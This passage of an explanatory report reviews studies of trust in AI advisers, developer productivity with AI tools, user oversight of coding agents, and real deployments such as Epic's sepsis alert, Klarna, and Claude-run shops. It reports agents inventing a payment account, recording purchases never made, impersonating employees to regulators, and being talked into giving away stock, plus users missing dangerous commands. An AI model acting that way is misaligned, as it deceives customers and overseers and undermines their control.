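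Those two experiments took place at different times, so the two groups of students may have differed. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning its 420 students to see the correct answers or not. The adviser's task was also harder, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. A good record made students much easier to mislead if they had seen the correct answers, but if they hadn't, the gap between the two advisers was small enough to be due to chance.

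Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it when they see evidence of errors, rather than building it up through good experiences. In the fourth experiment's first chat, before the adviser had any record, the AI changed the minds of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. In the first experiment, an adviser that was always wrong changed the minds of 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first chat and 35% in the fourth. Its influence didn't decline this way when students didn't see the correct answers.

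The third experiment partly contradicts this conclusion. Among students with the always-right adviser, 67% switched if they had seen the correct answers and 38% if they had not. With roughly 50 people in each group, that gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Seeing that earlier advice was right seems to make people rely on the adviser more, at least when following the next advice means giving up an answer that feels certain.

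The results also show why surveys of trust can mislead. In the first experiment, students rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet most had just followed its advice. In the second, students correctly reported that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but they had relied on all three equally.

Students received all the advice in a single session and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The AI also made mistakes on purpose and was instructed to defend them as persuasively as it could. A model that makes an unintended mistake may give it up more easily when a user objects.

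### Do people forgive a person more easily than an AI?

Many researchers have argued that people give up on machines too quickly. Nourani and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people who had seen an algorithm make an error tended to choose a human over it, a mistake when the human is less accurate. Other research has found "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust a computer too much.

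The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues paired participants with either GPT-5 or another participant, without telling them which. Errors reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than that of human advisers. In the fifth chat, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. But the AI was so much more persuasive to begin with that, even with a mixed record, it was at least as persuasive as a person who had always been right. Across all five chats, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

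This doesn't show that people prefer an AI's advice to an expert's, because the human advisers were ordinary participants. About half the time, they argued against their own original answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made a false statement in 35% of chats, compared with 5% for the AI. One explained a balloon by saying that helium "makes it defy gravity." Participants may have given these advisers little credit for being right because their explanations were poor.

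### Why people react so differently

Feedback explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues' participants could work out after every trial whether the aid had been right, and their trust followed its reliability. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without being told the true diagnoses. Their trust did not become better calibrated as they went along, even though each assessment came with a reliability score and an image showing what had influenced it.

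Knowledge can take the place of feedback, as it did for the insect experts. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were no better at resisting the adviser. Few called themselves advanced, so this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

Recognising a single error may not be enough to lower trust either. In the third experiment's early chats, when the adviser disagreed with students who didn't see the correct answers, those students agreed with true claims 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. They evidently detected some of the false claims, but this didn't make them more sceptical of the same adviser later. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

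People's confidence in themselves also matters. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more. This would explain how someone can distrust an adviser and still follow it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence in their own answer to the fifth question was only 21%, so even a poor adviser may have seemed better than a guess. In the third experiment it was 95%, and far fewer students followed an adviser they knew to be unreliable. The insect experts could also rely on their own judgment, which was a good alternative to the classifier.

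These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has tested them all together. The results may also conflict partly because of what the researchers measured. Nourani and colleagues asked people about trust but never gave them a decision in which to rely on the classifier. If the explanations are right, the same person could react in both ways to the same product. For example, a programmer may quickly lose trust in an agent when its code crashes within a minute, but may not discover a mistake in its tax advice for a year.

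### Checking less after a run of successes

People become complacent when, after a run of successes, they cut back on checking more than the evidence justifies. Checking somewhat less is sensible, because a good record is a reason to expect fewer failures, but rare failures can still be worth looking for.

Suppose reading a command before an agent runs it takes 10 seconds, and repairing the damage from a bad one would take 10 hours. If the reader always catches bad commands, reading all of them saves time as long as more than one in 3,600 is bad. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 10,800 commands without a bad one, so someone who stops reading after 200 good commands has seen far too few to rule it out.

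Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

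The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with complacency, but it may also reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked quickly reached 50 requests more often than careful ones did. Either way, a long run of safe requests can't explain why about 83% of testers missed the command early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check.

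In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so the high rate is not strong evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they haven't stopped paying attention altogether. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or more worth their time.

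If readers catch only 13.6% of bad commands, reading every command saves time only when more than about one in 490 is bad. A user who skims may therefore be right that the requests waste time, but skimming leaves them with little protection.

### What happens over months of use?

Few researchers have followed people's trust in AI for longer than one session. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, people's confidence in their solutions was 35 percentage points higher than their accuracy,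 and more people thought a solution was correct than thought they could prove it.

This suggests that even daily users can be badly overconfident when a problem is hard to check. It doesn't show that months of use made them overconfident, because accuracy fell with difficulty, not over time. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the study as exploratory.

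Much larger records show how people's supervision of agents changes with experience, but not how well they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when Claude stops or the user interrupts it), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

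Anthropic interprets this trend as a change of strategy: new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the trend reflects skill rather than complacency. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions could rise with experience even if users watch less carefully. A new user can block an unwanted action by refusing permission, but someone who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, on which Claude needs more help. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

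The rise in automatic approval could also have innocent explanations. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted. Others may have had good reason to supervise less. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

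To separate skill from complacency, researchers would need to know what share of an agent's mistakes new and experienced users each catch. Anthropic's usage records don't include this. Its experiment with dangerous commands measured it, but only within single sessions, so it can't show whether people get better at spotting mistakes over months of work on their own projects.

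## Can users tell how much an AI tool helps them?

A user who catches every mistake an AI tool makes may still misjudge how much it helps. To measure the help, they would need to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without the tool, and nobody can observe both. Users have to guess the time without the tool, but researchers can estimate it by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI.

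### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for the research group METR. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

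Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings than the developers did, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists.

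The 19% comes from fitting the equation

$$\log T=\alpha+\beta A+\delta\log F,$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI is $e^{\beta}-1$. Including the forecast matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%.

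The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The AI was unreliable, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge about them. The developers already knew the code well, which left less room for help. They were also too optimistic about AI.

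The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, checking, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 minutes. They also spent time writing prompts. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than without AI, but any time saved there was too small to make up for the extra work.

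The developers' optimism about AI helps explain the slowdown because they were free not to use it. Anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, so a weak tool alone would not have produced a slowdown. However, several developers said that taking part in an experiment had led them to overuse AI.

Experience with Cursor made little difference. Developers who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The paper originally reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience was faster with AI. A second developer later corrected their self-reported experience to over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speed-up for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

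After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have valued something other than speed, since one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". People may also mistake easier work for faster work.

The 19% figure comes from experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, so it is a poor guide to current agents. METR has since found it harder to run the same kind of trial.

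### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming popular. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, allowing AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with no effect in either group.

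METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

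A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If they submit only the nine, the measured saving will be 4%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49%.

This argument assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI speeds up most, but the first trial gives reason to doubt their judgment. The blogger TFD found some support for the assumption in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The tasks developers held back would therefore probably have shown larger gains, but nobody knows how much larger.

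Recording time had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy.

A newer design avoids refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares the two models with each other, but doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

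### Working faster and doing more valuable work

People who ask how much AI helps may be asking about speed (how quickly someone finishes a given task), output (how much they produce), quality (how good the work is) or value (how much the work is worth to the person, their team or their customers).

METR (2026) illustrates the gap between speed and value with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request five. With AI, both take one hour. The value of the engineer's work is

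$$\sqrt{\text{documents}\times\text{pull requests}},$$

so the best plan is to spend half of an eight-hour day on each. Without AI, that produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests, worth about 1.8. With AI, it produces four of each, worth 4, so value rises 2.2 times. But the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report working three times as fast. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

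The gap arises because people do more of the tasks that AI makes easier. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that someone does only because AI makes it easy, such as building an attractive dashboard that a project hardly needs.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on how the question was worded. The speed and value estimates are compatible, as the engineer's case shows, but METR gives several reasons to doubt their size.

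METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, though they may also have overcorrected or done different work. Two questions about value should have produced matching answers but did not. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

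Survey respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, developers in the first trial believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. Their measured speed was 0.84 times normal. The survey covered different people and measured value rather than speed, so its respondents may have been right, but the trial shows that people can believe in a gain of this size while losing time.

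Users sometimes give lower estimates of an AI tool's benefit than other measures do. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The calculated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Several of the staff also estimated their own speed-ups, and all gave lower figures. The calculated figures are probably too high, because the model usually estimated longer times than people did and some of the work was optional. The staff's own estimates may therefore be more accurate.

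### Twice the output at one company

Output is easier to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

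The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect over the whole period at about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

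Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, but after nine months it had roughly doubled. Someone who judged the tools by the initial increase would have greatly underestimated their eventual effect. The developers may have become more skilled, but newer models also arrived during those months, and it is unclear from the data how much each contributed.

The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, although their number per developer rose 1.4 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the extra code had often broken things, developers would probably have had to undo more of it. But counting reversals would miss unnoticed faults and a gradual build-up of messy code like the one Orlanski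 and colleagues found.

### More code but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied how much of the extra code becomes finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, it matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

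| What the researchers counted | Level with AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The most likely reason for the decline is that people still have to review code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. To see what this implies, take one stage of the work in which code and human effort have equal weight. If the amount of code is multiplied by $x$ and human effort stays the same, the output of that stage is multiplied by

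$$\left(\tfrac12x^{-3}+\tfrac12\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

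Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. AI agents increased coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the companies' software output rose less than coding productivity did.

This helps explain how programmers can feel that a tool has transformed their work when it has barely changed what customers receive. While writing code, they see the effects at the top of the table every hour, but they may rarely see those at the bottom.

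Even specialists still disagree about how much the extra code is worth. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, but still calculates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

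### Does longer use make self-reports more accurate?

The developers in the first trial learned little from it about how AI affected their speed. On average, they estimated beforehand that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterward that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased it by 19%. They were better placed than ordinary users to judge the effect because they did nearly half of their tasks without AI, but each completed only about 15 tasks.

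That is too few to detect a 19% slowdown. Suppose a developer does eight tasks with AI and eight without, and the times typically differ from what the developer expected by a factor of two. Even with perfect records, AI would appear to save time in nearly a third of such comparisons. Chance would also make AI look worse than it is to other developers, so it can't explain why the group as a whole was so optimistic. Their expectations and the feeling that the work took less effort are more likely reasons.

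In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Some of the difference may be real, since output at the company with 802 developers kept growing with use. But people who believe in a tool also tend to use it more. None of these studies tracked the same people's estimates and measured gains over many months, so there is no good evidence yet that long use makes estimates more accurate.

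Self-reports are much better evidence of what people want than of how much AI helps them overall. The refusals in METR's second trial show that many developers strongly preferred working with AI, whatever its effect on their speed. TFD's analysis suggests that developers also have some idea of which tasks AI helps with most.

A user who wants a better estimate can copy the trial by listing tasks in advance, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and recording how long each takes. If the user's task times vary as much as those in the trial, about 16 tasks with AI and 16 without would give an 80% chance of detecting that AI halves the time. Detecting a 19% slowdown would take about 250 of each.

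## What happened when organisations moved from pilots to daily use?

Organisations can check their impressions of an AI tool against records of calls, sales or patients. The most thoroughly measured case involves a hospital alarm that predates today's chatbots.

### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. It is a fairly simple statistical model, not a language model. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

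*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis alert on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Over ten months, these patients had 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

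NHLBI, a US government health institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it sent alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. About 6,900 stays had an alert, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so roughly seven in eight were false alarms. The model caught something that a clinician had missed in only 7% of sepsis cases.

Epic's sample was large enough, but its analysis defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers explains that the analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are a poor guide to when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging cases that staff had begun to treat.

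Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. A hospital that adopted the alert because it worked well elsewhere could have got much worse results.

### The version that held up

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals could also adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems from the moment each system switched to the new version. That version's AUC ranged from 0.82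 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. The old version ran in the background on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

The early claim about accuracy therefore held up in routine use, but the alert was far from equally useful everywhere:

| Health system | AUC | Score at which the alert catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
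|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Even the 60% figure leaves out some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. When those patients are included, catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means catching about 42% of the total.

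Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Klarna's first month

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced results from the first month of a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI. In its press release (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*), the company reported that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and, as Fortune (2024) reported, expected a $40 million financial improvement.

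The comparison with human agents may not have been fair, because an assistant that handles two-thirds of chats may well get the easier ones. Suppose that before the assistant was introduced, human agents took 5 minutes on the easiest two-thirds of chats and 23 minutes on the rest. Their average would be 11 minutes, but the fair comparison for the assistant would be 5 minutes. Satisfaction scores have the same problem, since people with simple questions are easier to please.

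Klarna's own figures are consistent with this. If 700 people each worked 160 hours in a month, they would have about 3 minutes per chat to handle 2.3 million chats. The gap between 3 minutes and 11 could exist because human agents often handle several chats at once, or because the chats were easier.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept its AI assistant. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

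*Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), a Polish trade article, later simplified the story. Its headline states that Klarna laid off 700 workers and learned a lesson about AI, whereas Klarna had said that the assistant did the work of 700 people. The article also says that Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases, which fits Siemiatkowski's account better. Klarna has continued with AI, opening a waiting list in November 2026 for a personal assistant that finds and buys products, as its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced.

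### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to answer simple customer calls. In late July 2025 the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, ITPro reports. Weeks later it reversed the job cuts and apologised. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

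The 2,000 calls would not have justified 45 job cuts even if the figure was right. At 37.5 hours a week, 45 people work about 1,700 hours, so each call would have had to take 50 minutes of staff time. The bank may have counted on other savings or expected calls to keep falling.

The Finance Sector Union disputed the figure, saying that call volumes were rising and pointing to requests for overtime, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Both sides could have been partly right, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls grows by more than that. The bank didn't specify what it had overlooked.

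The bank wrongly used a few weeks of call figures to forecast how many staff it would need, but this doesn't show that the bot answered calls badly. A staffing mistake like this is harder to undo than a poor choice of software, because experienced staff may not come back.

### A trial that ended with a no

McDonald's began testing automated drive-through ordering with IBM in 2021. IBM promoted the system as fast and accurate even in difficult conditions, International Business Times reports. The trial ran for about two and a half years in roughly 100 restaurants, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*. In June 2024 McDonald's told franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July. CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders* reports that customers had complained that the system got even simple orders wrong.

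Complaints are weak evidence of a high error rate when a system takes many orders. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions that Popeyes UK reported 97% accuracy in a pilot of its own system. If that means 97% of orders were right, a restaurant with 500 drive-through orders a day would get 15 of them wrong. A hundred such restaurants would get 1,500 orders wrong a day, more than enough for customers to keep posting funny videos of the mistakes.

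The McDonald's trial worked as a trial, though journalists often describe it as an AI failure. The company tested the system in a small share of its restaurants for long enough to decide against expanding it. Its conclusion was narrow, as the memo obtained by Restaurant Business mentions successes and a plan to explore voice ordering more broadly. About a month later Taco Bell embraced the same kind of technology, and McDonald's still expected to use it, according to Fortune (2024).

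### Shops run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people filled the shelves.

In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items. But it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius said it would end discount codes. It was offering them again within days, but a tester who left after the announcement would have concluded that it learned from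 criticism.

The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius better tools, including a list of what it had paid for each item, so it is hard to separate the effects of the models from those of the tools. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, installed as Claudius's boss, was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds.

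Claudius's finances improved partly because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing it for bargains. They were also slower to look for other weaknesses, so Anthropic brought in reporters from the Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The improvement held with customers who dealt in good faith, but not with people determined to cheat.

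By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could do much better at running the office business. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked a similar agent to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

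Andon Labs has also moved on to larger businesses, with worse results. An AI-run café in Stockholm took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, which PYMNTS reported under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The same article mentions that the agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and impersonated two employees in emails to regulators. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the agent's running costs matched or exceeded sales. Ten customers a day would each have to spend about $33 to match sales in the first two weeks.

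Many of the first visitors probably came out of curiosity. Poor management, the location or the season could also explain the fall, and nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison. An AI-run shop in San Francisco also lost money, and five months after it opened, its starting $100,000 was down to $60,000. New businesses run by people often lose money at first too, so these losses don't prove the agents are worse than human managers.

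Results in a simulation can be a poor guide to results in a real business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where agents run a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,200. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real online businesses based on their own ideas. Eight of those on display had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. Unlike simulated customers, who follow the program's rules, real customers have to find the website and want what it sells. The real businesses are also new, so these early figures may not reflect how they will perform over time.

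### What pilots leave out

A short pilot contains few unusual cases. If one customer in 5,000 has a problem that the assistant handles badly, a pilot with 500 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. At that rate, Klarna's first month would have included about 460. Some of these would have looked fine at the time, because a badly handled refund may not lead to a dispute until weeks later.

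Heavy use also causes failures that no single conversation would reveal, as when the Fortune journalists all sent requests at the same time. An office pilot with ten users may never receive that many requests at once.

Another difference is the work needed to connect a tool to the rest of the organisation. Lorica (2026) found in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that successful agents often relied on years of earlier data and software work. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to help fans. A pilot can avoid this work by using a small, clean copy of the data. In the sepsis case, the missing piece was a blood test, since some hospitals take and analyse blood more slowly than others.

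People who join a pilot are often enthusiasts who rephrase failed requests, put up with delays and warn each other about weak spots. Developers also watch pilots closely. When an employee convinced the AI agent Claudius that a colleague had been elected to run the business, the project's overseers took back control. A company that bought such an agent might have nobody monitoring it.

Staff turnover slowly removes this knowledge. A clerk at the San Francisco shop told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that he sometimes ignores the AI manager when it sends him to the back room, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. The manager also keeps mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it, which a new clerk might try to do. The manager can forget things too. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026)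 reports that when the manager dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the policy it had written itself.

These differences usually make pilots look too good, but some have the opposite effect. Staff may need months to learn a tool, and the cost of connecting it to other systems comes before most of the benefits. At the software company with 802 developers, most of the gain in output came only after months of use, so a short pilot would not have captured it.

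### Did 95% of pilots fail?

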